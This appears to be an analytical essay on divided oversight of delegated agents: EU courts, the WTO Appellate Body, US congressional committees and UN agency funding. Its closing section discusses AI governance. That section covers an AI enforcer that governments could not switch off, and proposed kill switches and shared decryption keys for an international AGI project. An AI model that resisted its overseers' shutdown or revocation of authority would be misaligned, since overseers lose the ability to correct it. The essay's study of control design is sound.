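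This partly answers Stone Sweet and Brunell, since a threat need not be likely to affect cautious judges. It also means that the judges will sometimes retreat from an override that would never have come, and sometimes provoke one they did not expect. Larsson and Naurin conclude that the possibility of override matters to the EU court but is a blunt way to balance its independence against its accountability. They report that the judges followed governments' views more closely where a qualified majority could change the law than where a change required unanimity. Legal merit alone gives no reason to expect that difference, so it is better evidence for the spatial model than a simple match between briefs and rulings.

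A court can also make concessions to a government while ruling against it. It may give the government several years to comply, or word the ruling so vaguely that almost any response would comply. Studies that record only who won miss these concessions and make the judges look bolder than they were.

### When the governments united

The governments did override the court after a British pension case. Douglas Barber's employer made him redundant when he was 52. A woman made redundant at that age would have received a pension at once, but the scheme made men wait. On 17 May 1990 the court ruled that such pensions counted as pay, so men and women had to receive them on equal terms.

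To limit the cost, the judges said that people could not generally use the ruling to claim a pension for the period before it. They did not make clear whether the ruling covered pensions paid after it or only pensions earned by work done after it. The first reading would have cost pension funds tens of billions of pounds. All twelve governments wanted the second, cheaper reading and wrote it into a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty.

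The court adopted the governments' reading in October 1993, a few weeks before the treaty came into force. But a year later it held that the protocol did not cover the right to join a pension scheme. Part-time workers whose employers had excluded them, most of them women, could therefore claim for work going back to 1976.

United governments thus got the rules they had written, while the judges kept expanding the law around those rules. Stone Sweet and Brunell think this was typical when governments tried to nullify a ruling. Larsson's thesis, *Minoritarian Activism*, puts more weight on unity. It describes governments as often divided between social and liberal market economies, which protects the court, but finds that backlashes happen when they are united enough. Under the old Council rules, governments friendly to the court could block a change in ordinary legislation with 23 of the 76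 votes, so the judges could safely side with a fairly small minority.

National courts show a similar pattern. *Political competition and judicial independence* (2023) presents a model in which a legislature split among many parties finds it harder to enact its plans, and courts become more likely to intervene. The paper also finds that, across a sample of democracies, more fragmented legislatures are associated with judges who are more independent in practice. A rival explanation is that politicians tolerate independent courts because they expect to lose office and want protection afterwards. The model's result doesn't depend on the chance of a change in government, but in real countries strong competition and fear of losing office tend to occur together.

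### Agents or trustees?

Some scholars think that researchers who look for threats misunderstand the role of judges. In *Agents or Trustees?* (2008), the political scientist Karen Alter argues that governments choose international judges for their professional reputation, authorise them to use their own judgement, and expect them to act on behalf of someone else, such as the public or the law's beneficiaries. She calls such people *trustees*. Governments cannot control a trustee by threatening to rewrite the contract, so they argue with it publicly and try to persuade others that it is wrong.

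Giandomenico Majone, who studied European regulation, explained why governments might want judges they cannot control. A government that promises free trade will be tempted to break the promise when a local industry is in trouble, and nobody will believe the promise if the government can also instruct the judge. It therefore does better to appoint someone whose aims differ from its own and to give up control. On this view, a judge who rules against the governments is doing what they appointed her to do. Stone Sweet and Brunell apply this idea to the European court, and add that the court can determine the scope of its own authority.

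If the trustee account is right, division among the governments adds little to the judges' room to act. That room is discretion, because the founders granted it, and the judges would keep it even if the governments agreed. If division is what protects the judges, they should lose some of that room once the governments agree. The two accounts make different predictions in the following situations.

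| Situation | If judges are trustees | If division protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that were split unite against a line of rulings | The rulings continue | The judges narrow them |
| An override needs a qualified majority instead of unanimity | No change | The judges pay more attention to governments |
| Governments unite against an answer that is legally clear | The judges give it anyway | The judges delay it or blur it |
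| An election makes an override impossible | No change | The judges rule more boldly |

The difference Larsson and Naurin report between voting rules favours the second account, while the rulings on part-time workers' pensions fit the first. Both accounts may be partly right. A court may follow its professional judgement in most cases and count votes in the few that governments care strongly about.

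Verfassungsblog (2025) reported in December that claims based on individual rights, which pensioners, consumers and migrant workers often bring, succeeded at the EU court 16 percentage points more often than businesses' claims about tax, intellectual property and other economic matters, even though the businesses had larger and more experienced legal teams. This suggests that the judges have aims of their own, although rights claims might also be stronger in law. If the gap widened when governments were split and narrowed when they agreed, division would be the likelier source of the judges' freedom, while an unchanged gap would support the trustee account.

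EU judges serve renewable six-year terms, and in practice each depends on her own government for renomination. If researchers knew how each judge had voted, they could see whether judges favour their home government as their terms run out. But the court issues a single judgment without dissents and keeps its deliberations secret, so neither researchers nor governments have this evidence.

### How one member disabled the WTO's appeal judges

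The WTO's Appellate Body had stronger protection against override than the European court, but it still lost its power to hear cases. Under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, a panel's ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, including the loser. The WTO's founders reversed this rule in 1995, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The appeal judges served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case.

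Members could also adopt a binding interpretation of the trade agreements by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. If the stable range argument is right, the judges could rule almost as they liked.

The United States objected most to their decisions on *zeroing*, a method of measuring dumping, which means selling exports below their home price. Suppose a firm charges 100 dollars at home and sells one shipment in America at 90 and another at 110. The average American price equals the home price, so on average there is no dumping. American officials counted the first shipment as dumping of 10 and the second as zero, which gave an average of 5 and a reason to impose a duty. From 2004 the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against versions of this method. The US government said it had never agreed to give up zeroing, and in 2007 it asked the other members to change the rules to allow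 it. Most opposed the change.

American officials also complained that the judges treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent, missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, and kept hearing cases after their terms had ended. The officials could not reverse any of this, but they could use the consensus rule to block the appointment of replacements.

The United States at first made selective use of its power to block appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American on the body, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean, citing rulings he had helped write. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

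The Appellate Body's judges were aware of the danger, yet in September 2016, four months after the United States objected to Chang, they again ruled against a form of zeroing. One would expect this of trustees, but also of judges who thought that no government would go as far as closing the court.

A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and governments have done it in more than twenty cases. By disabling the appeals body, the United States gave every member back the veto that losing governments had before 1995.

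The Appellate Body still had no judges in 2026. A group of 130 of the WTO's 166 members had proposed to start filling the seats month after month, and the United States had objected each time, under presidents of both parties. The European Union, China, Japan, Britain and several dozen other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover its disputes.

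| Decision | What happens if members disagree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a ruling | The ruling takes effect | The judges |
| Appoint a judge | The seat stays empty | Any member that wants fewer rulings |

The United States let the Appellate Body lapse, much as Russia let the Syrian investigation lapse by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. The United States did not need a veto because the judges' terms were already running out.

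It is less clear that division had let the judges stray from what their principals wanted. Most members approved of the zeroing rulings and would probably have upheld them in a vote, so those rulings did not stray from what the membership as a whole wanted, though one powerful member disliked them. The vast majority of members did oppose the judges' acceptance of briefs from outside groups, which is better evidence that the voting rule protected the judges from the members.

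### More committees, weaker Congress?

In the United States, an agency's overseers include the president, both chambers of Congress and their committees. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission urged Congress to put one committee in each chamber in charge of homeland security. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees with authority over the new department. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) examined how such arrangements affect Congress's influence.

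Scholars had made conflicting predictions about how oversight by several committees affects lawmakers' control of an agency. Several committees might find problems that one would miss, and their separate demands might overwhelm the agency's resistance. But each might also leave the work to the others, as in Gailmard's model, or they might fail to agree on a response while the president acts alone. Party leaders might also coordinate the committees well enough that their number doesn't matter.

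Clinton and colleagues tried to survey all 6,690 executives who administered or managed federal programmes. A third of them, 2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of the survey. It covered 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. The executives rated how much influence congressional committees, the White House and others had over policy in their agency. The researchers then subtracted each executive's rating for the committees from their rating for the White House, giving a scale from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the president).

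The survey also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency and grouped the answers as none, 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 9 or more. Across 95 agencies, each step up this scale was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Going from no committees to nine or more would move the balance by 1.1 points, roughly the difference between an agency where both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one where the president still has a good bit but Congress has only "some".

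The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Clinton and colleagues also compared executives within the same agency, whose work can attract different amounts of attention. Those in the more political parts of the Defense Department, such as the Missile Defense Agency, reported seven or eight committees on average, and those in less visible parts reported three or four. The effect within agencies ran in the same direction but was much weaker, with each step up the scale moving the balance by less than 0.1 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

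Agencies with many tasks might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to control, so the researchers accounted for the number of policy areas each agency handled, as well as how liberal it was and whether it mattered to Bush's agenda. They doubt that committees had multiplied in response to the president's influence, because the rules of each chamber fix committee jurisdictions in the short run. Executives who said that the White House was becoming more involved did not report more committees. The Democratic majority also had less influence relative to the White House where more committees were involved, so party leadership did not solve the problem.

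### Did the agency gain room, or did the president?

The survey result may have little to do with disagreement. For 30 agencies, Clinton and colleagues could identify the committees that career executives named as most relevant, from 3 for the National Labor Relations Board to 21 for the Department of Agriculture. They used roll-call votes to place each committee's middle member on a left–right scale, and placed the agencies' career staff on the same scale. The number of committees still had a detectable effect on the balance between Congress and the president, but the spread of the committees' positions did not.

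This supports free riding and difficulty coordinating as the explanation more than it supports conflicting aims. But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weak. In 25 of the 30 agencies, at least one committee stood to the left of the staff and at least one to the right. So few agencies faced committees all on one side that the study could show little about the effect of agreement.

The survey also measured Congress's influence relative to the president's, not the agency's influence over its own policy. Suppose an agency's executives score both branches at 3, for a balance of 0. If more committees become involved and Congress falls to 2 while the White House stays at 3, the balance moves to +1 and the agency has probably gained some room. If Congress stays at 3 and the White House rises to 4, the balance is also +1, but the agency is under tighter control. In the second case,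 division among the committees has helped the strongest overseer, which is closer to capture than to autonomy.

The researchers had separate scores for the two branches, and comparing how each changed with the number of committees would help to distinguish these cases. Executives' impressions are only indirect evidence, however. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, a later study, warns that such surveys exist for few periods and that people in different programmes may use the scales differently. An executive may also notice a phone call from the White House more readily than the gradual influence of a committee whose objections she has learned to avoid.

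The agencies' policies would be better evidence. Bush stood to the right of the career staff in all 30 agencies and of every committee's middle member. The policies of agencies with many committees should therefore have moved towards what their staff wanted if the agencies had gained autonomy, and ended up to the right of what their staff wanted if the president had gained control.

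## How do divided governments try to keep control, and what does it cost them?

A board that cannot agree on new orders still has other means of control. Its members can let a mandate expire, refuse to appoint a director, withhold money, place their own people on the staff, put private pressure on officials, or leave. Most of these instruments require a joint decision to set up, but far fewer require one to use, so dissatisfied governments turn to them when they lack the votes for anything else.

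| Instrument | Must the members agree to set it up? | Must they agree to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes | No, a state that can block renewal can end the mandate |
| Choice of director | Yes | Yes, though under a consensus rule one state can keep the post empty |
| Common budget | Yes | Yes to cut it, but one state can withhold its share |
| National staff | Yes, on the recruitment rules | No |
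| Earmarked grants | Yes, to permit them | No |
| Informal pressure | No | No, but the others have to tolerate it |
| Withdrawal | Usually in the founding treaty | No |

### Deadlines, vacancies and budgets

The river board shows how much control an expiry date can restore. The states want inspections set at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and under the four-vote rule a director with a permanent mandate could set them at 70. If her mandate instead lapses each year unless four states renew it unchanged, and a lapse means no inspections at all, she needs the vote of state 30. That state is 30 points from zero and will accept nothing above 60, so her limit falls from 70 to 60. Under unanimity she also needs state 10, which will accept nothing above 20, so her limit falls from 90 to 20. Under simple majority the deadline changes nothing, because the board could already hold her to 50.

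Deadlines thus add the most control on boards where correction is hardest, but those are also the boards where one member can most easily end the work. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, although 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. The panel closed at the end of April, as the Syrian investigation had seven years earlier. The sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force with nobody at the UN to report on breaches. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team. Russia had shared control of the UN panel but has no say in the new team.

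A threat to block renewal can also lead to a compromise. In August 2025 the United States wanted to end the mission of the UN force in southern Lebanon, which had been there since 1978. Other Security Council members wanted it to stay. The two sides agreed to extend the mission one last time, to the end of December 2026.

Governments that can block appointments may be tempted to do so in retaliation. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) choose its senior officials by consensus. In July 2020 Azerbaijan and Tajikistan objected to extending the term of the official who monitors press freedom, and Tajikistan also objected to the head of the human rights office. Other governments then withheld their consent from the remaining candidates, and all four of the organisation's top posts stood empty for more than four months.

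A government can use its funding, which it controls alone, to gain more influence over decisions it shares with other governments. The United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget in the 1980s but had one vote among more than 150 in the General Assembly. In 1985 Congress decided to pay no more than a fifth until members' votes on the budget reflected their contributions. The Assembly kept equal votes, but in December 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors something close to a veto.

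### Who watches the staff?

Governments need information to control their agent, but the agent often supervises the people who are supposed to provide it. Jankauskas (2021), in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*, sets out the rules for the evaluation offices that judge whether an organisation's programmes work. At the IAEA, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the International Organization for Migration, the administration controls the choice of chief evaluator and the office's budget and work plan. At the WHO, the board of member states approves the office's budget, and the director-general must consult the board before appointing or dismissing the chief evaluator.

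Divided governments can keep control by having their own nationals in the secretariat. People usually see these officials as a way for each government to watch the secretariat. The officials also let governments watch one another, since an official from one country will notice when a colleague favours a rival country.

Suppose the river agency sends inspectors out in pairs from different states, and an inspector from A wants to hide a spill at a factory in A. She needs her partner to keep quiet. If B is A's only ally and the agency draws her partner at random from the other four states, she has a one in four chance of getting an ally. If the agency sends teams from three different states instead, she has no chance of hiding the spill, because at least one colleague will come from a state with no reason to protect A. If all five states were allies, any partner might keep quiet. Mutual monitoring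 therefore works better when the overseers distrust one another, but distrust weakens every instrument that depends on a vote.

Giving governments a say over an institution's staff has its own drawbacks. Officials on loan may serve their own governments in ways the others never accepted, as the American technicians did in Iraq. A government under inspection may also use nationality as a reason to exclude people. The usual IAEA safeguards agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors, which reassures the state about who enters its plants but can leave the agency short of the people who know those plants best. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that this removed about a third of its core group for Iran.

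### Private pressure and the threat to leave

The strongest member often needs formal instruments least. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. In ordinary times members follow the written procedures, which give the leading state less weight than its power would warrant. When its vital interests are at stake, it intervenes informally, using its access to the management and to documents that have not yet reached the board. The other members tolerate this because the organisation would be worth less to them if the leading state left. If it intervenes too often, they lose their reason to take part.

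Stone had earlier studied IMF loans to the former communist countries in the 1990s. The IMF was supposed to suspend payments when a borrower missed its targets, and he found that these suspensions were shorter for countries that received a lot of American aid. His account may explain why Copelovitch and Powers saw so little American influence in their averages, since a state that intervenes for a handful of borrowers and leaves the rest to the staff will barely show up in data on 159 countries. But the same argument makes the theory hard to refute, because it fits years without interference as well as years with it, so testing it requires researchers to identify the vital interests beforehand.

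Growing institutions may offer more openings for such pressure. Jetschke observes in *When international organisations grow, power spreads* that as organisations gain authority, they tend to divide it among more organs. This creates checks and balances, but it also makes coordination harder and leaves gaps that informal power can fill. A government with staff to follow every committee will find those gaps sooner than one with a mission of three diplomats.

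A state can withdraw without anyone's consent, but leaving can move the institution further from what that state wants. Suppose state 10, the river director's strongest critic, quits, and the treaty still requires four votes for any change. The four remaining states must now agree unanimously, so the director can go to 90 instead of 70. If they lower the threshold to three votes, she can still go to 70. The withdrawal cuts her budget by a fifth, but it also removes an opponent.

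The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in 2011 because American law required it to cut off funding when the agency admitted Palestine as a member. Heldt and her co-authors treat the admission as slippage by the secretariat. This seems wrong, since the member states admitted Palestine themselves, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions. The United States was objecting to a decision by the collective principal to which it belonged. It left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023, and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

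At the WHO, by contrast, the other members responded to the US withdrawal by taking on more of the cost. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. Its share of the compulsory dues had been 22 per cent, and it had also given large voluntary sums. The remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars, and raised their own dues by 20 per cent. The WHO became smaller, and its assembly gained control of a larger share of the remaining budget.

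### How earmarks turn one principal into many

Funding is the means of control that has changed the most. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham distinguishes funding rules by who decides how much each state pays and who decides what the money is for. With compulsory dues, the members decide both together. With unrestricted voluntary gifts, each donor chooses the amount, but the board still chooses the purpose. With restricted voluntary gifts (earmarks), the donor chooses both. The board may still meet and vote as before, but its members have become multiple principals over the earmarked money.

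The founders of the UN expected compulsory dues to pay for its regular work. Voluntary funds appeared early, with UNICEF in 1946 and a programme of technical assistance a few years later, but the rules generally let the organisation decide how to allocate the money. Graham traces the shift away from this to looser rules on earmarking, which members began to adopt in the 1960s but donors used heavily only from the 1990s. This is a poor example of deliberate design, because the governments that agreed to the exceptions were not choosing the system that grew out of them.

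By the early 2020s, roughly three-fifths of the UN system's income was earmarked, according to *Financing the UN Development System*, an annual report by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation and the UN's trust fund office. Compulsory dues brought in about a fifth, and unrestricted gifts a tenth or less. The mix varies widely between organisations. The table uses 2018 figures that Jankauskas collected. Its last column includes unrestricted gifts as well as earmarked funds, so it is an upper limit on the earmarked share.

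| Organisation | Income in 2018, millions of dollars | Share from sources other than compulsory dues |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | 6,676 | 100% |
| UN Development Programme | 5,517 | 100% |
| UN refugee agency | 4,338 | 99% |
| WHO | 2,901 | 83% |
| International Organization for Migration | 1,863 | 97% |
| UN Environment Programme | 742 | 68% |
| International Labour Organization | 692 | 44% |
| UNESCO | 684 | 51% |
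| IAEA | 668 | 38% |

Together, these nine organisations received about 92 per cent of their income from sources other than dues. Those that write standards or carry out inspections depend much more on dues than those that deliver aid.

### Do donors gain control, or does the agency get to choose?

An earmark changes what an agency does only if it exceeds what the agency would have spent on that purpose anyway. Suppose the river director has 50 million euros and would like to spend 20 million on factory laboratories and 30 million on farms. If the states earmark 15 million for laboratories, she adds 5 million of her unrestricted money and puts the other 30 million into farms, as she wished. If they earmark 30 million for laboratories, the farms can get no more than 20 million. A donor that gives a small earmark to an agency with plenty of unrestricted money may receive detailed accounts of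 its own project and have no effect on the total spent on that purpose. Once unrestricted money falls to a tenth of income, the agency has little it can shift to offset earmarks.

The agency can respond by choosing its donors. It draws up more proposals than it can carry out and takes each one to whichever government is likely to fund it. Its bargaining position depends on who else can do the work. A donor that wants to build clinics can insist on its terms because it can choose among several UN agencies, development banks and charities, but one that wants a nuclear plant inspected by someone acceptable to both sides in a war has only one agency to turn to. Seeking donors for each project also favours some ambitions over others, because the staff can expand only into work that a donor likes. An agency funded in this way may take on a great deal that its board never discussed while losing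 the ability to move money to a problem no donor has noticed.

A comparison of two UN bodies suggests that earmarks alone do not determine who is in control. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) manages projects for others and is funded by what they pay. Heldt and her co-authors found little sign of slack there. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also depends heavily on earmarked money, which pays even for key posts at headquarters, yet they gave it their highest score for slack. UNOPS has few permanent staff and hires people for each project. UNODC was formed by a merger in 1997 that inspectors still considered incomplete more than a decade later. It answers to one commission for drugs and another for crime, each with its own budget, and another UN agency hires most of its field employees. Donors could influence UNODC's appointments, but only a few did, so the membership as a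 whole did not regain the control it had lost.

### When the agent is divided too

The organisation that governments want to bring back under control may itself be divided. In *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017), Heldt compares the European Commission during the eurozone crisis of 2015 with the WHO in the 1990s. She concludes that states regain control more easily when the organisation is not fragmented, when they monitor it through one central channel, and when they can credibly threaten a penalty such as a budget cut.

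The Greek debt talks show how quickly governments can stop an institution that needs their approval before it acts. In February 2015 the European commissioner Pierre Moscovici showed the Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, a draft statement that Varoufakis says he was ready to sign. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the meetings of eurozone finance ministers, replaced it with a stricter text, and the talks broke up that evening. The Commission could put forward ideas, but the loans came from the governments and needed their approval, so the ministers could block its draft within hours.

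Member states had a harder time regaining control of the WHO. In 1993 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates 28 UN bodies, reported that the WHO was not doing enough to improve local health systems. Member states froze its regular budget, and major donors cut their contributions. But by then voluntary contributions had overtaken the regular budget, so the assembly was tightening control over the smaller part of the WHO's funding.

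Even principals who agree with one another can fail to control an organisation whose parts respond to them to different degrees. In *International organizations as collective agents*, a 2014 study of the WHO, Graham argues that we should think of such an organisation as a *collective agent*. The WHO has a headquarters in Geneva and six regional offices. Governments in each region choose their regional director, so the director-general can't simply replace one who ignores the assembly's priorities.

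A penalty on a collective agent falls mostly on members that did nothing wrong. Suppose an agency has six offices with 20 million euros each, and one of them gains the equivalent of 3 million by pursuing a project of its own. If the board can cut only the total budget, and the cut falls equally on every office, it must cut 15 per cent to cancel that office's gain. The cut totals 18 million euros, of which 15 million comes from offices that did as they were told. The board may reasonably decide to put up with the project, and the office can foresee that.

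Heldt's two cases differ in how far the principals agreed, as well as in the structure of the agent. The finance ministers of 2015 disagreed on many things, but most wanted strict conditions for Greece. The WHO's members had no comparable common position, which may explain part of the difference in outcomes. Fragmentation within the agent can also be another form of division among its principals. When each region's governments choose their own director, they gain a means of control that the full membership lacks, and a regional office that defies Geneva may be doing what those governments want.

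### Which agents slip away?

So far, more control has meant less slack, as long as the principals can apply it. Two comparisons of international organisations test this.

Heldt and her co-authors used 23 reports by the Joint Inspection Unit to examine sixteen UN institutions, one of them at two dates. They looked for four reactions by member states: hiring someone to evaluate the organisation, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget and reducing its staff. An organisation scored 1 if it faced three of these, 0.7 if it faced two, 0.3 if it faced one and 0 if it faced none. They also scored each organisation on four features: whether staffing rules favour the secretariat or the members, whether outside groups have wide access, whether the head has passed authority down to subordinate units, and whether the mandate is vague.

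They used *qualitative comparative analysis*, which searches for combinations of features that regularly accompany an outcome, and found two combinations that accompany slack. Both include staffing rules that favour the secretariat, combined either with wide access for outsiders or with dispersed authority and a vague mandate. Together they cover nine of the eleven cases of slack. Counting the scores one feature at a time shows which feature is most closely associated with slack.

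| Feature | Slack where the feature is present | Slack where it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing rules favour the secretariat | 10 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Wide access for outsiders | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Authority dispersed inside the organisation | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Vague mandate | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

Control of staff stands out because slack was generally lower where the members, rather than the management, held it. The World Tourism Organization, which the researchers scored before and after a large reorganisation, fits this pattern. Its staffing rules moved in the members' favour and its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3, although it also dispersed authority more widely, which should have increased slack. The main exception is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where the management controlled hiring but there was little slack. The FAO has a precise mandate and gives outsiders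 little say. It also relied on temporary workers, who have little chance to develop a common purpose, and issued 6,477 short-term contracts in a single year, almost twice the number of its regular staff.

The mandate's vagueness made almost no difference by itself. This casts doubt on the idea that divided governments lose control because they agree to vague mandates. A vague mandate may give staff autonomy only if they also choose their own colleagues.

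The measure of slack is a serious weakness, however, because it consists of the principals' reactions. The UN Conference on Trade and Development got a mark for slack partly because its voluntary income fell from 36.8 million dollars in 2007 to 30.7 million in 2010, but donors had other reasons to save during the financial crisis. The researchers acknowledge that budgets may fall for unrelated reasons, and that their method finds slack only after the principals have punished it. The second problem is more damaging for research on divided oversight, because the method will find no slack if a board is too divided to set up a committee or cut a budget, however far its agent has strayed. The study is useful evidence on how organisations are built, but it can't show whether disagreement among overseers gives those organisations more freedom.

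### Some agents do not want to escape

In *More control–less agency slack?*, Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) question the assumption that slack rises as control falls. Control limits what an agent can do but does not explain how hard the agent will try to get round those limits. They measured control and slack separately in eight major international organisations. An earlier version of the study, in Jankauskas's dissertation, drew on official documents and 131 interviews with staff.

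The researchers assessed control by looking at the direct and indirect means by which member states restrict the administration. They assessed the inclination to slack by looking at routines, the informal habits that staff follow when they start, draft and carry out policies. These routines range from those of a servant, who waits for instructions and stays within them, to those of an entrepreneur, who looks for new tasks and for allies to support them. The degree of control did not determine whether staff behaved as servants or entrepreneurs. Some administrations with little supervision were not runaways, and some under tight control were far from servants.

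This is a good reason not to infer slack from weak controls, but it does not show that controls fail. Governments may supervise ambitious staff closely because they are ambitious, and leave dutiful staff alone. Tight control and entrepreneurial staff would then appear together even if the control was preventing a great deal of slack. Ruling this out would require following organisations over time to see whether control changed before or after staff habits did. The study also measures only what staff are inclined to do, which leads to slack only when they get away with doing it.

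The two research teams even interpret the same event in opposite ways. Heldt and her co-authors count a new monitoring committee as a sign of slack, while anyone measuring control would count it as a control. An organisation with many committees could therefore score high on both slack and control, and a reader comparing the two studies might conclude that supervision makes agents misbehave.

Heldt and Jankauskas complement each other on the World Food Programme. In Heldt's comparison, only that organisation and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) showed no sign of slack. ICAO's members take part in its daily management and in choosing its professional staff. The World Food Programme, by contrast, gives its regional and country offices considerable authority, lets outside groups take part, and reports to both the UN and the FAO. Jankauskas describes its relationship with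 its members as *stewardship*, in which the administration tries to balance the members' competing wishes, and they trust it and control it lightly and informally. If he is right, the programme stayed loyal to two sets of overseers because it looked for solutions that suited all of them. But his evidence on this point comes from a single organisation whose purpose, feeding people in emergencies, few governments oppose.

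### What control costs

Closer supervision is worth paying for only when an agent would otherwise cause large enough losses. Suppose closer oversight of the river director costs 3 million euros a year and prevents four-fifths of the losses from slack. If she has ambitions that would cost the states 10 million, oversight saves them 8 million. If she is a loyal official whose lapses cost 2 million, it saves only 1.6 million, and the states would do better to trust her. This comparison holds only if the states agree on what counts as a loss. If she favours farm sampling, which A wants and C detests, A will find her trustworthy and C will want to pay for an auditor.

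Governments appear to vary how much control they keep over an agency according to its job. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, finds that they give EU agencies different degrees of formal independence depending on whether an agency regulates, authorises, implements or informs. The dilemma is that an agency needs freedom to use its expertise, and that freedom makes it harder to control. Formal independence may not match independence in practice, but the pattern suggests that governments deliberately limit their control.

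Divided governments have more trouble limiting their controls, because each can add new ones without asking what the others have already added. The institution's work then suffers. Reliance on temporary staff may have kept the FAO under control, but it also undermined continuity. Heinzel and colleagues found that aid projects with earmarked money did worse on average than those with core money. Controls that a single state can use alone, such as loaned staff, earmarks and private access, can also let that state capture an agent that the board as a whole no longer directs.

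The Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed several of these costs. The WHO cut its budget for outbreaks and emergencies from 469 million dollars in 2012–13 to 228 million in 2014–15, when its income was under pressure and donors had tied most of it to purposes they chose. The epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 2014. Money was only one cause of the delay. An independent panel also criticised the WHO's leadership and its failure to act on early warnings from its own staff, and headquarters had limited authority over the regional office for Africa.

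In May 2022 the WHO's members agreed to work towards compulsory dues that would cover half of its core programme budget by 2030–31. The assembly would then again make decisions that donors had been making one by one, and its members would have to agree on them.

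## What would divided oversight mean for an AI system enforcing an agreement among rival governments?

An AI system might need much less money and staff from its overseers than a human institution does, which would leave them fewer ways to control it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that governments with different values could use such a system to hold one another to a compromise. The governments would design it to pursue the agreed terms, then give it enough power, including military power, to enforce them.

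The idea of an AI enforcer assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Nobody has built such an enforcer, and Finnveden and colleagues call the idea speculative. They think an AI system could preserve some goals for a very long time, including a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. It would be enough for the system to stop flagrant violations and rarely interfere with anything else, even if it judged some borderline cases differently than its creators would have.

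An AI system enforcing an agreement among rival governments would be meant to solve what political scientists call a *commitment problem*. Suppose states A and B share territory worth 100 and are equally strong. The damage from a war now would leave each with 40, so both prefer to keep 50. But B expects that in ten years A will be strong enough to take 70 and leave B with 30. A can promise not to, but B has no reason to believe the promise, so B may fight now for its 40. If an AI system could hold A to the equal split, B would have no reason to fight.

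This works only if A can't switch the system off in ten years' time. In Hawkins and colleagues' sense of the word, an agent's principals can revoke its authority, so the more reliably the system solves the commitment problem, the less it is an agent. The closest human parallel is Majone's judge, whom governments appoint because they will not be able to control her. Finnveden and colleagues also consider a middle course, in which an institution resists every change except those that come through a few approved channels, such as a vote. If changes can be made by vote, much depends on the voting rule.

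### Who decides in the more detailed proposals?

The proposals that describe governance in detail leave enforcement to governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that developed the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. The note's author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

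The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could take them alone. Forethought explains that giving the other countries real influence over only a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Those few, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of them, and so could any four of the other eight founders. (The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the second condition.)

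The plan has no procedure for breaking a deadlock, and the effect of a deadlock would depend on the decision. If the members could not agree to deploy a model, it would stay unused, which is the cautious outcome. But the draft treaty also lists enforcement among the major decisions, and a deadlock there would leave a breach unpunished.

Leaders of every founding government would have access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The switches are there in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has succeeded. Each of the nine founders would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. If a government can use its switch alone, any one founder can stop the system, and any four can prevent a restart that requires decryption.

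*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban instead of a joint project. The ban, proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit others, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

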